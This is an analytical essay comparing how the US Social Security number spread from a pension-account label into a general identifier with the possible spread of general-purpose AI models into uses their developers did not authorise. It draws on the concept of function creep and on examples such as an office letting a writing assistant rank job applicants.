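# The Social Security number as a precedent for general-purpose AI models spreading into unauthorised uses

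## The number, the models and the argument that compares them

The Social Security number (SSN) is a nine-digit number that the United States government has issued since 1936 to record workers' earnings for Social Security, the country's public pension scheme. Over the following decades it became the country's unofficial general identifier, which tax offices, banks and hospitals use to match records to people. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks on instruction, and people now use them in fields that the models' developers did not plan for, did not test for or had ruled out. The number's history looks like a precedent for the models' spread, but whether it is one depends on whether the models are spreading for the same reasons.

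### An account for each worker

Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935. A retired worker's monthly cheque would depend on his or her total earnings in covered jobs, across all employers, between January 1937 and the age of 65. This required keeping a running total for each worker for decades, starting with about 26 million people. The Social Security Board took on the task, and the Social Security Administration replaced it in 1946.

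The planners could not identify accounts by name because too many people shared the same one. A Washington telephone book listed about 33 John Smiths and 18 Mary Joneses, according to Cronin (1985) in *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration*. The planners also considered fingerprints, but dropped the idea because the public linked fingerprinting with crime. The Board first chose a code of three letters and five digits, but other federal agencies used tabulating machines that read only digits. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration's own journal, describes several more schemes that came before the one the Board settled on in June 1936: three digits for the area of registration, two for a group number that helped clerks check punch cards, and four for a serial number. This format allowed for nearly a billion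 accounts, and the machines of other agencies and many private companies could already process it.

Registration began in November 1936, and post offices did most of the work. They gave forms to employers, who passed them to their staff, and postal typists then copied each worker's details onto a numbered sheet. One part of the sheet became the worker's card and the other went to the Board's records office in Baltimore. The Board asked nobody for proof of identity. Cronin explains that it wanted a simple process to encourage people to cooperate, and saw no compelling reason to check. That was reasonable enough for a pension ledger, since a worker gained little by having wages credited to a stranger. But the card only showed an employer which account to credit and did not prove the holder's identity.

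Employers reported each worker's name, number and wages, twice in 1937 and every quarter from 1938. Clerks punched the details onto cards, and tabulating machines posted the wages to the ledger with the matching number. When the worker claimed a pension, the Social Security Board computed the amount from that ledger. The Board's poster *Your Social Security Account* (1937) shows a specimen account with a name, an account number and the wages employers had reported.

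The Social Security number existed to match wage reports to the right worker, because benefits depended on recorded wages. Under the original rules, set out in *The 1936 Government Pamphlet on Social Security* (1936), the family of someone who died before drawing a pension would receive 3.5 cents for every dollar of wages earned after 1936. A worker on $25 a week for ten years would have earned 25 × 52 × 10 = $13,000, so the family would get $455. If one employer's reports were credited to the wrong John Smith, that payment would be wrong.

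Recording wages was the "sole reason" for the number according to Cronin, and its "sole purpose" according to the 2009 history. Both accounts come from inside the agency, which might prefer to attribute the later uses to others. But the pamphlet and the poster date from before most of those uses and describe the same narrow purpose. Congress had also left farm workers, domestic servants, the self-employed, government employees and several other groups out of the scheme. Together they made up about 40 per cent of the working population, which suggests that the number was not designed to identify every American.

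### What a general-purpose model is and how people get it

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained broadly enough to do many different tasks on instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound into a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Further training rewards the kinds of output people want. The result is a very large set of connection strengths, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

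The same model weights can summarise contracts and find bugs in code, without a separate program for each task. The EU's AI Act includes this breadth in its legal definition of a general-purpose model, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Such a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and suitable for building into many different downstream systems.

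GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product in which the developer, OpenAI, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Most people use models through chat products like this. Companies can build a model into their own software by paying for an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. A developer can also publish a model's weights as files for anyone to download.

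Anthropic, an American developer, sells its model Claude Fable 5.2 to subscribers through its own chat applications and to programmers through an interface. Programmers pay $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send and $40 for every million they receive, and they can buy from Anthropic directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so they can monitor access and cut it off.

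Developers do sometimes cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users at once, but much weaker evidence that it can find and stop a single unwelcome use, since Anthropic could not even separate its users by nationality.

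A developer has less control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). By 27 July seven providers were offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*). Moonshot's licence requires some larger businesses to sign a separate agreement with it before any commercial use. A breach would give Moonshot grounds to complain or sue, but the company cannot switch off copies held by others, which would keep working even if it closed its own service.

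### Developers, adopters and users

Suppose a furniture shop pays to run its website's customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The company that trained the model is the developer. The shop is the adopter, because it has put an existing tool to a new use, and a customer who asks the chatbot about a late sofa is the user. One person can be both adopter and user, as when a solicitor pastes a client's file into a chat product to use the model for legal work.

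EU law uses slightly different categories. In the European Commission's text, a business that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a "deployer". "Deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. "Adopter" covers all three groups, because a new use can begin with any of them.

The issuer is the body that creates the tool and hands it out, which is the Social Security Administration for the SSN and the developer for a model. A university that prints the number on student cards is an adopter. The user of a model has no close counterpart, because people whose numbers an organisation collects have seldom chosen that use and the number performs no task for them, while someone who types into a chat product wants something and usually gets it. Anyone with an account can start a new use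 of a model, whereas a new use of the number required an organisation that kept files.

### The argument from precedent

No extended published comparison of the two cases appears to exist; the nearest work, by Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, brings the SSN and AI together to argue that AI makes lifelong identifiers unsafe. The argument that the number's history foretells the models' future therefore has to be put together from its parts. It has four premises:

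1. The uses of the SSN spread far beyond its purpose.
2. Identifiable drivers, that is, causes that push a tool into new uses, brought this about.
3. The same drivers act on general-purpose models.
4. Nothing in the models' situation cancels those drivers.

The conclusion is that general-purpose models will spread into uses their developers have not authorised. The possible causes to test are easy reuse; linkage (joining separate records about one person) and lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a tool once much depends on it); government demand; and weak control by the issuer.

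Without the premises about drivers, the argument rests only on a resemblance, and resemblances are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

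By the time the Social Security Board was choosing a format for the SSN, the United States Employment Service had already given numbers to some 12 million people, most of them out of work. According to Cronin, those numbers, like the SSN, had nine digits and began with a code for a place. The federal government issued both, but only the SSN became the national identifier. A forecaster in 1935 who knew only what the numbers looked like could not have told which would spread.

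In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions that would rule out bad analogies of this kind. The features that the two cases share must be causally related to the further feature being inferred, and nobody can have shown that the new case lacks the essential properties and causes of the known one. The first condition is why the argument needs premises about drivers, and the second is why it needs a premise about what might cancel them. If models did spread into many unauthorised uses, but for reasons that never applied to the SSN, the forecast would be correct but the precedent would not have supported it. Remedies drawn from the number's history would then address the wrong causes.

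The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also contains the objection that Hesse's causal condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link to rely on. On this view, a strong correlation can support an argument from analogy in place of a known cause.

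That is a fair point about analogy in general, but it helps little here, because the SSN is one number in one country and a single case can't show a correlation. Besides, Franklin was only asking for a test ("Let the experiment be made"), which is a much weaker conclusion than a prediction. Likewise, a precedent can justify planning for a possibility even when the evidence is far too weak to predict it.

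The premise that the same drivers act on language models is harder to establish than it looks. Each driver may have been enough by itself to spread the Social Security number into new uses, or the drivers may have worked only together. For example, government demand may have mattered as much as it did because so many files already used the number. If the drivers worked only together, finding one or two of them at work on language models would not be enough to support the argument, and a missing one could defeat it.

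Hosted models are the biggest problem for the argument, because their providers can switch them off, which might cancel the drivers of their spread. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everybody, whereas the Social Security Board could not switch off a number that an employer had already copied into a file. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded are much more like the copied number. The argument may therefore hold for open-weight models but fail, or hold only in part, for hosted ones.

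The two cases also differ in a way that no evidence about what drives the spread will change. The SSN had one purpose, so every new use departed from it. Developers sell general-purpose models on their breadth and may welcome uses they never thought of. The conclusion therefore covers only uses that developers do not authorise, rather than all new uses. Figures showing that more people use models for more things support it only if some of those uses are unauthorised.

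## How a pension account number became a general identifier

The Social Security Board, which issued the SSN, was also the first body to put it to a new use. The Social Security Act provided for unemployment insurance as well as pensions, and the state agencies that ran the unemployment schemes needed a way to tell workers apart. On 15 January 1937, two months after registration began, the Board decided that all of them should use the SSN instead of inventing their own numbers. *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, a chapter of the 1973 report by a federal advisory committee on computerised personal records, calls this step ironic but understandable in retrospect. Pensions and unemployment insurance came from the same Act and relied on wage records, so a shared number was an obvious saving.

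The decision also gave SSNs to many workers who had no pension account. At first the Board had issued numbers only to people aged 64 or younger in jobs that Social Security covered. But state agencies were using the number, and some employers preferred to hire people who already had one. After a few months, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number*, the Board's pension bureau began issuing a number to anyone who applied, even if the Board had no wages to record for them.

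The same history puts the total at about 35 million numbers by mid-1937. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Number Chronology* gives a lower figure, about 30 million applications processed by 30 June. Both figures exceed the 26 million workers the Board had planned for.

### An order that changed little for 18 years

In 1943 the Civil Service Commission, which managed the federal workforce, proposed using the SSN to number every federal employee. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 22 November with *Executive Order 9397 Numbering System for Federal Accounts Relating to Individual Persons*, which went well beyond the Commission's request. It required any federal agency that set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals to "utilize exclusively" the SSN.

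Roosevelt's stated reason was "economy and orderly administration". Some 70 million people already had an SSN, so the government could use it instead of paying for more numbering systems. The order required the Board to assign an SSN to anyone for whom an agency needed one. On request, the Board also had to tell an agency what a person's number was or whose number it had. The agencies had to keep this information confidential and repay the Board for its work.

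The repayment rule soon became an obstacle because Social Security did not cover most civil servants. They had never applied for numbers, and the Commission, which had asked for the order, could not get the money to pay for issuing them. According to the 1973 committee, it did not begin numbering its staff until November 1961.

The order applied only to new systems, and the armed forces and the tax authority already had working ones. A Social Security Administration staff paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*, says that other agencies had "no real incentive" in the 1940s and 1950s to change how they kept records. A single number might have saved the government money overall, but each agency would have had to pay to convert its own files.

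Many accounts nevertheless treat the order as the start of the number's spread. *The Story of the Social Security Number* dates the expansion from the order, and the Congressional Research Service describes federal use of the number as based on it. Route Fifty's *@INFO.POLICY* (1999), a column on information policy, warns against concluding that the order led directly to the expansion. The dates support the column. The Board's extension came almost seven years before the order, and the next large one came 18 years after it. Although the order instructed agencies to use the number, the 1973 committee found no evidence that it had any practical significance before 1961, and knew of no case in which anyone had invoked it to make an agency use the number or to stop an agency from using it.

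### Taxes and computers

In 1961 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided, after discussions with the Social Security Administration, to identify taxpayers by their SSNs. According to the committee, many people regarded this as the largest single push towards wider use of the number. Congress amended the tax code the same year to let the Treasury require an identifying number from anyone who filed "a return, statement, or other document", but the law did not specify which number. The IRS adopted the SSN as its official taxpayer number in 1962, and Congress wrote it into the tax code only in 1976.

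The tax authority had already been handling SSNs for 25 years. The 1935 Act made the Bureau of Internal Revenue, as the IRS was then called, responsible for collecting Social Security taxes. The first regulation to mention the number, issued by the Bureau in November 1936, required employers to put each worker's number on their tax returns. The Bureau had used the number only to label Social Security wages, but now it would identify a person for income tax in general, including people who had never worked in a covered job.

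The Social Security Administration accepted the change. Its staff paper acknowledges that the tax use had no relationship to the Social Security system "as such", but says the agency's staff considered it "entirely appropriate". In the same year the agency reworded the card to include tax among its purposes but kept the words "Not for identification".

Using the number for tax gave many more people a reason to have one, remember it and report it correctly. The Civil Service Commission's long-delayed numbering of federal employees also went ahead as an offshoot of the tax programme. Some chronologies list the Civil Service first, in 1961, and the IRS second, in 1962, because they use the year the IRS formally adopted the number rather than the year it decided to.

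In the 1930s few organisations apart from the Board had needed a numeric identifier for processing data. As government agencies and businesses moved their files to computers in the 1960s, they too needed a way to tell apart people with the same name. Most adults already had an SSN, which could serve this purpose. The committee observed that even organisations that needed an identifier for only one of their own systems were likely to choose the SSN "because it is available".

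Computerisation probably also weakened agencies' old reason for keeping their existing numbering systems, which was the cost of changing them. An agency that was already rebuilding its files could change its numbering as part of the same job, at much less extra cost than in 1943.

The Social Security Administration, which issued the numbers, was computerising too. By 1964 its index of 200 million names filled 2,005 reels of magnetic tape, though staff still searched it on microfilm readers. In 1970 the agency introduced its first electronic check on whether a number was genuine. In 1972 it created the Numident, an electronic master file with one record for every SSN ever assigned, and by 1979 it had finished adding the old applications to that file, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number*.

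Tax use of the number and computers arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the later spread. The period before 1961 is more informative, because agencies mostly did not use the numbers even though tens of millions of people already had them and agencies had a presidential order to use them.

### Patients, soldiers and savers

After the tax decision, federal departments began adopting the number, usually on their own authority. In 1964 the Treasury, by internal policy, required buyers of one series of savings bonds to give their SSNs, and in 1973 it extended the rule to a second series. In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and most people aged 65 or over then needed an SSN to enrol. In 1966 the Veterans Administration began using the SSN for hospital admissions and patient records.

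The military took about seven years to replace its serial numbers with Social Security numbers. Sources usually date the change to either 1967 or 1969. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense adopted the Social Security number for all service personnel in a 1967 memorandum, and it replaced the old serial numbers on 1 July 1969. However, the 1969 date holds only for the Army and the Air Force. The National Archives' *Service Numbers and Social Security Numbers* dates the change to 1 January 1972 for the Navy and the Marine Corps, and to 1974 for the Coast Guard.

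*Social Security Number Justification Memos*, a page from the Defense Department's accounting service (DFAS), explains in retrospect that the military used the Social Security number widely because a common number let separate information systems exchange data with far fewer errors. The department has since decided that identity theft makes such wide use unacceptable, and it tells its staff to avoid the number where they can.

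By the late 1960s the Social Security Administration was somewhat concerned about the spread of the number. Its *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* describes "ever-increasing demands" from organisations outside government to use the number, and says people were already considering it as an American standard for personal identification. The agency had concluded that it "cannot prohibit" uses unrelated to its programmes, and its commissioner was setting up an advisory council on what to do.

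An internal task force reported in 1971 that the number had "ceased to be merely a 'social security number'". It proposed a "cautious and conservative" position, with the agency doing nothing to promote the number as an identifier. But it also recommended that the agency issue numbers to children in schools, as a cheap way of tightening the system, and consider cooperating with particular health, education and welfare uses. The school proposal may have been sensible administration, but it would have given numbers to still more people who had no wages to record.

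### Congress makes the number hard to avoid

From 1970, Congress took over from the departments as the main source of new uses. An act of that year required banks, savings and loan associations, credit unions and stockbrokers to collect the SSNs of all their customers and to report transactions of more than $10,000 to the IRS with the customer's number attached. In 1983 Congress required a number for every interest-bearing account and set a $50 penalty for people who failed to supply one.

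The number's use next spread to benefits. The Social Security Amendments of 1972 required the Social Security Administration to issue numbers to anyone who applied for or received a benefit paid from federal funds, and to all legally admitted immigrants on entry. *The Story of the Social Security Number* lists a 1975 requirement to have an SSN to qualify for "federal benefits", but the agency's chronology describes that law more narrowly, as a condition for one programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Food stamps followed in 1977, school lunches in 1981, federal loans in 1982 and housing programmes in 1988. In *Bowen v. Roy*, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement against a family's religious objection, accepting it as a reasonable way to prevent fraud.

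The states had also been using the number, and the Privacy Act of 1974 briefly put some of those uses in doubt by limiting when an agency could require it. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 removed most of that doubt by allowing states to use the SSN to identify people in administering taxes, public assistance, driving licences and vehicle registration, and to require people to provide it. The Act did not oblige states to use the number, so each state decided whether to put it in its licence files. A federal commission quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that the two laws together had essentially preserved the status quo, "namely, widespread collection and use of the number".

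The number then spread from adults to children. In 1973 it was nearly universal among adults but much less common among people of high-school age or younger. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 required parents to give the SSN of every dependant aged five or over on tax returns due after 1987. Congress lowered the age to two in 1988 and to one in 1990. A parent could still refuse, but would lose the tax credit for that child.

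Meanwhile, the Social Security Administration had made it easy to comply. In August 1987 it began a trial in which parents could request a number while registering a birth with the state. The agency's chronology places the trial in New Mexico, while its later history describes a pilot in three states. By the end of 1991, 45 states had joined. The later history reports that by 2009 over 90 per cent of parents were using the service, which produced more than 4 million numbers a year. No law requires citizens to have a number from birth, but most now do because the tax rules give parents a reason to want one and they can request it when they register the birth.

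The welfare reform law of 1996 required states to record the SSNs of people who applied for marriage, professional, occupational and commercial driving licences. States also had to include the number on death certificates and in records of divorces, child support orders and paternity decisions. The Congressional Research Service explains the licence rule as a way to trace parents who owed child support and had moved to another state. Michigan sued to avoid collecting licence applicants' numbers and lost. The court found that Congress had properly used its spending power to make the requirement a condition of federal money for the state's child support programme.

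The government later reversed some of this expansion. An immigration law, also from 1996, set standards that would have required an SSN on driving licences themselves, but Congress repealed them in October 1999. The agency's history lists the law under 1997, apparently because it was part of a spending act for that fiscal year. In 2003 the agency stopped issuing numbers to people who needed one only for a driving licence.

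President George W. Bush loosened Roosevelt's order on 18 November 2008. In 1977 a federal commission had recommended amending it so that agencies could no longer cite it as authority for demanding people's numbers, but nobody had acted on the advice. *Amendments To Executive Order 9397* (2008) replaces "shall" with "may" and strikes out "exclusively". The Social Security Administration's own history wrongly says this rescinded the order, but agencies kept their permission to use the SSN and lost only the duty to do so. The change had little effect, since by then separate statutes required the number for taxes, bank accounts and most benefits. By December 2008 the Administration had issued over 450 million numbers (including those of people who had died), about 13 times as many as by mid-1937.

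### Private firms

Some private firms collected SSNs because the law required them to. Employers needed the number for wage reports from the beginning, and banks needed it from 1970. After the September 2001 attacks, regulations under the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to check new customers' identities and obtain a taxpayer number, which for a citizen is the SSN.

Many other organisations simply asked people for the number. According to the Congressional Research Service, Americans might have to give it for such things as insurance policies, hospital admissions, store charge accounts, car purchases, utility accounts and club memberships. Firms used it to exchange data about credit risk, follow patients between providers and check the backgrounds of new employees. No general federal law stops a business from asking for the number. Customers may refuse, but the business may then refuse to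 serve them, although some states have passed their own restrictions.

*The Story of the Social Security Number* attributes this private use to the number's universality. Government requirements led nearly everyone to get one, which made it convenient for firms to use. That seems partly right, but firms took an interest in the number before it was universal. Some employers favoured applicants with SSNs in 1937, and outside organisations were pressing the agency about the number before the 1970 banking law. At that point, most of the legislation described above did not exist and few children had a number, but most adults did, which was probably enough for a lender or an insurer.

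Private adoption of the number is much harder to date than public adoption. A hospital or shop could start asking for it without a statute, regulation or public notice, so there is often no record of who decided or why.

### Voter rolls and immigration checks

The most recent uses depend on the Social Security Administration's records as much as on the number. Since 1986 the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) has let government agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for public benefits. For decades it relied on records from the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and State. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give state and local officials a way to check whether voters were citizens, and the Social Security Administration to make its records available for this. DHS launched the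 expanded SAVE system two months later.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a check works. A state or local agency uploads details about a voter, such as a name, date of birth, or all or part of an SSN. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which searches its databases for a match and sends DHS the person's full name, date of birth, full SSN and citizenship status. SAVE then either confirms to the state that the person is a citizen or requests more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof. Officials can check many voters at once, which the old system did not allow.

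Some voter registration checks already used the number. Since 2004 the Social Security Administration has checked whether the name, date of birth and last four digits given by people who register without a driving licence match its records. The new check uses those records as evidence of citizenship, and it can give DHS all nine digits for a voter whose state had sent only some of them.

By September 2026 the expanded SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). NPR also reports that the system has wrongly flagged some eligible voters, so the number flagged is not a count of noncitizens.

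Citizenship entries in the Numident can be wrong, partly because the agency updates a person's details only when that person sends new information, and partly because it did not require evidence of citizenship or immigration status from every new applicant until 1978. Someone who got a number as an immigrant and later became a citizen may therefore still be listed as a noncitizen. The Supreme Court's opinion describes a Louisiana voter in this position. An out-of-date citizenship entry does not stop the agency from crediting wages to the right account, but it matters a great deal when a state uses it to decide whether someone may vote.

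In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded system, holding that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it again while the case continues. The majority relied on a provision of the same 1996 immigration law that had dealt with driving licences. Regardless of any other law, the provision bars officials and agencies from restricting the sharing of information about citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities. The majority thought this probably overrode the confidentiality rules.

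Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and two other justices dissented. Jackson argued that the provision stops officials and agencies from imposing restrictions but leaves in place those Congress has written into law. The majority called that distinction illusory, since an official who cites a law to withhold information is still restricting access to that information. Jackson also considered disenfranchising even a few lawful voters a greater harm than any the government would suffer from waiting (Lotz, 2026, *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*). The Court was ruling on an emergency request, so its view of the law is a prediction about the appeal, not a final decision.

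The government is also using SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, which NPR calls an unprecedented project. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a federal court that Homeland Security agents had used Social Security data to search for voting fraud (Knutson, 2026, *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court*). A former senior Social Security official alleges that members of the administration discussed recording millions of living people as dead to press immigrants to leave (Bramwell, 2026, *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push*). The allegation concerns a proposal, and it would need much stronger evidence to count as a use of the number.

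On 30 October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced a new Client Data System, covering everyone who has ever received an SSN. It brings together information that the agency already held in several places, including earnings, marriages, addresses, citizenship and staff notes on phone calls. The agency's stated purpose is faster and more consistent service. But *Without the person's consent* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the notice also allows the agency to give records to DHS on request "to identify and locate aliens in the United States".

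In a letter of 30 November, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia asked the agency to withdraw the rule or limit it to identity and location data about a specific noncitizen. They argued that the rule as written would let DHS use the records of anyone with an SSN for immigration enforcement, including people who had never dealt with the immigration system. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposes Trump Administration's Plan* (2026) adds that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the DHS agency that carries out deportations, would be among the recipients.

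### Who took each step

The table sorts the main steps by who made the decision. Some steps belong in more than one row. For example, the IRS chose to use the SSN for taxes, but Congress gave the Treasury the power to require it.

| Who decided | Main steps |
|---|---|
| The issuer | State unemployment insurance and numbers for all applicants (1937); registration at birth (from 1987); Client Data System (2026) |
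| Presidents and other agencies | Executive Order 9397 (1943); federal employees (1961); income tax (1961–62); savings bonds (1964, 1973); veterans' records (1966); the military (1967–74); state licence files (with Congress's permission from 1976); voter checks through SAVE (2025) |
| Congress | Power to require a taxpayer number (1961); Medicare (1965); banks (1970); federal benefits (from 1972); permission for state uses (1976); dependants on tax returns (1986–90); licences and family records (1996) |
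| Private firms | Hiring preferences (1937); credit, insurance, health care, utilities and retail accounts (mostly undated) |

The agency that issued the number took few of the steps that made it a general identifier, but two of its decisions made later steps easier by giving the number to people who did not need it for a pension. Other agencies introduced most of the new uses in the 1960s, and Congress introduced most of the later ones. The list of new requirements in the agency's history has 17 entries for 1970 to 1997, and all but one refer to legislation. That count exaggerates Congress's role because the list covers only official requirements and omits firms that asked for the number without being required to.

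Hardly anyone in these groups proposed a general identifier. The Carter administration said in 1977 that the Social Security card should not become a national identity document. The Reagan administration said it was "explicitly opposed" to a national identity card in 1981, the year Congress extended the number to school lunches and draft registration. The 1973 committee had already written that few people had openly proposed giving every American a universal identifier, but that officials and managers were making separate decisions that together were likely to produce one.

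## What function creep means

Writers on technology and surveillance call a gradual spread like the SSN's "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise new technology and new uses of data, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The change is "imperceptibly transformative", and for that reason people can contest it.

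### The definition applied to an office

Suppose a housing charity pays for an AI writing assistant to help staff tidy up letters and job advertisements. When a vacancy attracts 200 applications, a personnel officer pastes in the longest ones and asks for summaries. For the next vacancy, she asks for a summary of every application, with strengths and weaknesses. Later she asks which ten applicants look strongest, and within a year the hiring manager reads only the ten applications the assistant picks.

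The data-processing system here includes the AI model, the chat product, the applications and the office's routine for dealing with them. Similarly, a Social Security number can't process data by itself, so the system behind it consists of the number and the files, clerks and computers that use it.

A system's "proper activity" is what it is for, which may be much narrower than what it can do. Teaching notes on digital ethics titled *function creep* give the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though someone could crush a skull with it. The charity bought its assistant for writing, so writing was its proper activity. The notes also raise the question of who decides what a system is properly for, which Koops's wording leaves open.

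A change is transformative if it is a change of kind. Summarising 200 applications instead of 20 is the same activity on a larger scale, but choosing which applicants the manager will read about is a different one, because a poor ranking can now keep someone from getting a job.

"Imperceptibly" describes the transformation, so the new use need not be hidden. Everyone in the personnel office may know about the summaries and the list of ten but not notice that a writing aid has become a way of selecting staff, because they use the same window and subscription, and each request looks much like the one before. According to Koops, function creep causes concern partly because of the change and partly because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that it needs discussion.

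This lack of discussion leaves the change open to dispute. The manager can deny that anything important has happened, since a person still makes the appointment, or he can admit that it has and argue that the ranking is fairer than a tired reader's judgment. An applicant could challenge either claim.

Calling the change function creep doesn't settle the dispute. Koops notes that the label is pejorative, and that "creep" can suggest slowness, invisibility, stealth or uncanniness. But in his view, people who use it are mainly pointing out that a series of similar-looking steps has led to something different, and asking for a debate that never took place. The charity could hold that debate and decide to keep the ranking.

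### Neighbouring ideas

Feature creep is a change in the product. TechTarget's *scope creep* describes it as requests for extra features after the initial design of a software project. It would be feature creep if the assistant's maker added a button for comparing documents, whereas the charity's use of the assistant changed without any new feature.

Dual use usually means that a technology suits both military and civilian purposes. A tool can be dual-use before anyone has used it for either, whereas function creep happens over time.

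Function creep, unlike deliberate misuse, doesn't require an intent to cause harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) defines misuse as using a model for the kind of task it was made for, such as generating language, in order to cause harm. Someone who used the assistant to write threatening letters would be misusing it from the first letter, whereas the personnel officer meant no harm.

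Ordinary innovation is harder to separate from function creep, because it also often involves reusing an existing tool. *From Dishwashing to Dishwasher Cooking* (Cardinale and Runde) discusses people who cook food in their dishwashers. The literature calls this "user innovation in function", meaning a new use for a device that nobody has significantly altered. *Function creep* (Prins, 2011) treats function creep as an inherent feature of innovation, though one with risks for privacy and data quality. Koops distinguishes the two by whether people have acknowledged the change. If two offices ranked applicants in the same way, only an office that had never discussed it would be a case of function creep. The concept is meant to start a discussion, so this result fits its purpose, odd as it may seem.

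A system can also drift without taking on a new function. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that welfare systems have always both supported and controlled claimants, and that the balance between the two can shift while the system's overall role stays the same. Not every harmful system is a case of creep. Dedyaev describes MiDAS, a Michigan system that did the job the state had given it, detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, but did it badly and falsely accused tens of thousands of people.

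Function creep describes a change that has already taken place, while a slippery slope argument predicts that allowing one step will lead to a worse one. One instance of function creep does not make the next inevitable. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) describe how European Union countries tried to link their police DNA databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database and others had incompatible software, and five years after the deadline the network was still only partly working. They conclude that a technology spreads only when people take it up and make the necessary laws, machines and organisations fit together.

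### Whether the SSN's spread was function creep

Most official extensions of the SSN came through a public law, order or regulation. Koops's wording allows such decisions to count as function creep, as long as the people making them did not recognise how much they were changing. Some readings of Koops would exclude them. Dedyaev, for instance, summarises function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision".

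The use of Denmark's police DNA database, which Bøge and Lauritsen treat as a case of function creep, also spread partly in public. Denmark set up the database in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder and sexual assault. The law did not let police register burglars, but it did let them register unidentified DNA from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm noticed this and began collecting cigarette butts and drink bottles that burglars had left behind. In early 2001 they matched one suspect to four of these traces, and he eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. The police publicised their method, and other districts copied it. People could read about each success in the news, but nobody had decided that a database for serious crimes should become one for burglaries. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all the others in the database, but parliament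 did not change the law to let police register burglars until 2005.

The SSN fits this pattern fairly well until about 1970, since even Social Security staff had seen nothing wrong with using it for taxes. After that it is harder to argue that nobody noticed, because an internal task force, a federal committee and Congress had all taken up the problem by 1974. Legislators had therefore been warned when they later extended the number to children's tax records and marriage licences. Even so, its use kept spreading under administrations that denied wanting a national identity document, so officials may have seen the change without fully acknowledging it. "Imperceptible" is too strong for the later period, but Koops's complaint about missing acknowledgement still partly applies.

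The change in kind probably came in 1961, when the government adopted the number for income tax. Unemployment insurance had stayed close to the number's original purpose, and Roosevelt's order had changed little in practice. The tax decision meant the number would identify people in dealings that had nothing to do with Social Security. One could instead date the change to 1966, when veterans' hospitals began using the number for patients, because income tax still concerned earnings. A second change in kind came in 2025. Officials had mostly used the number to identify whose file they were looking at, but the government then began using the records behind it as evidence of whether voters were citizens.

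### How writers on AI have used the term

Bommasani and colleagues applied the term in 2021 to foundation models, their name for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They used "function creep" and "dual use" for the same risk, that people could use a model for purposes its makers had not foreseen. Their main example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. In the process, CLIP learned to pick out detailed facial features. OpenAI ruled out facial recognition and other surveillance in CLIP's model card, a document describing the model's intended uses, but people could still adapt the model to those tasks.

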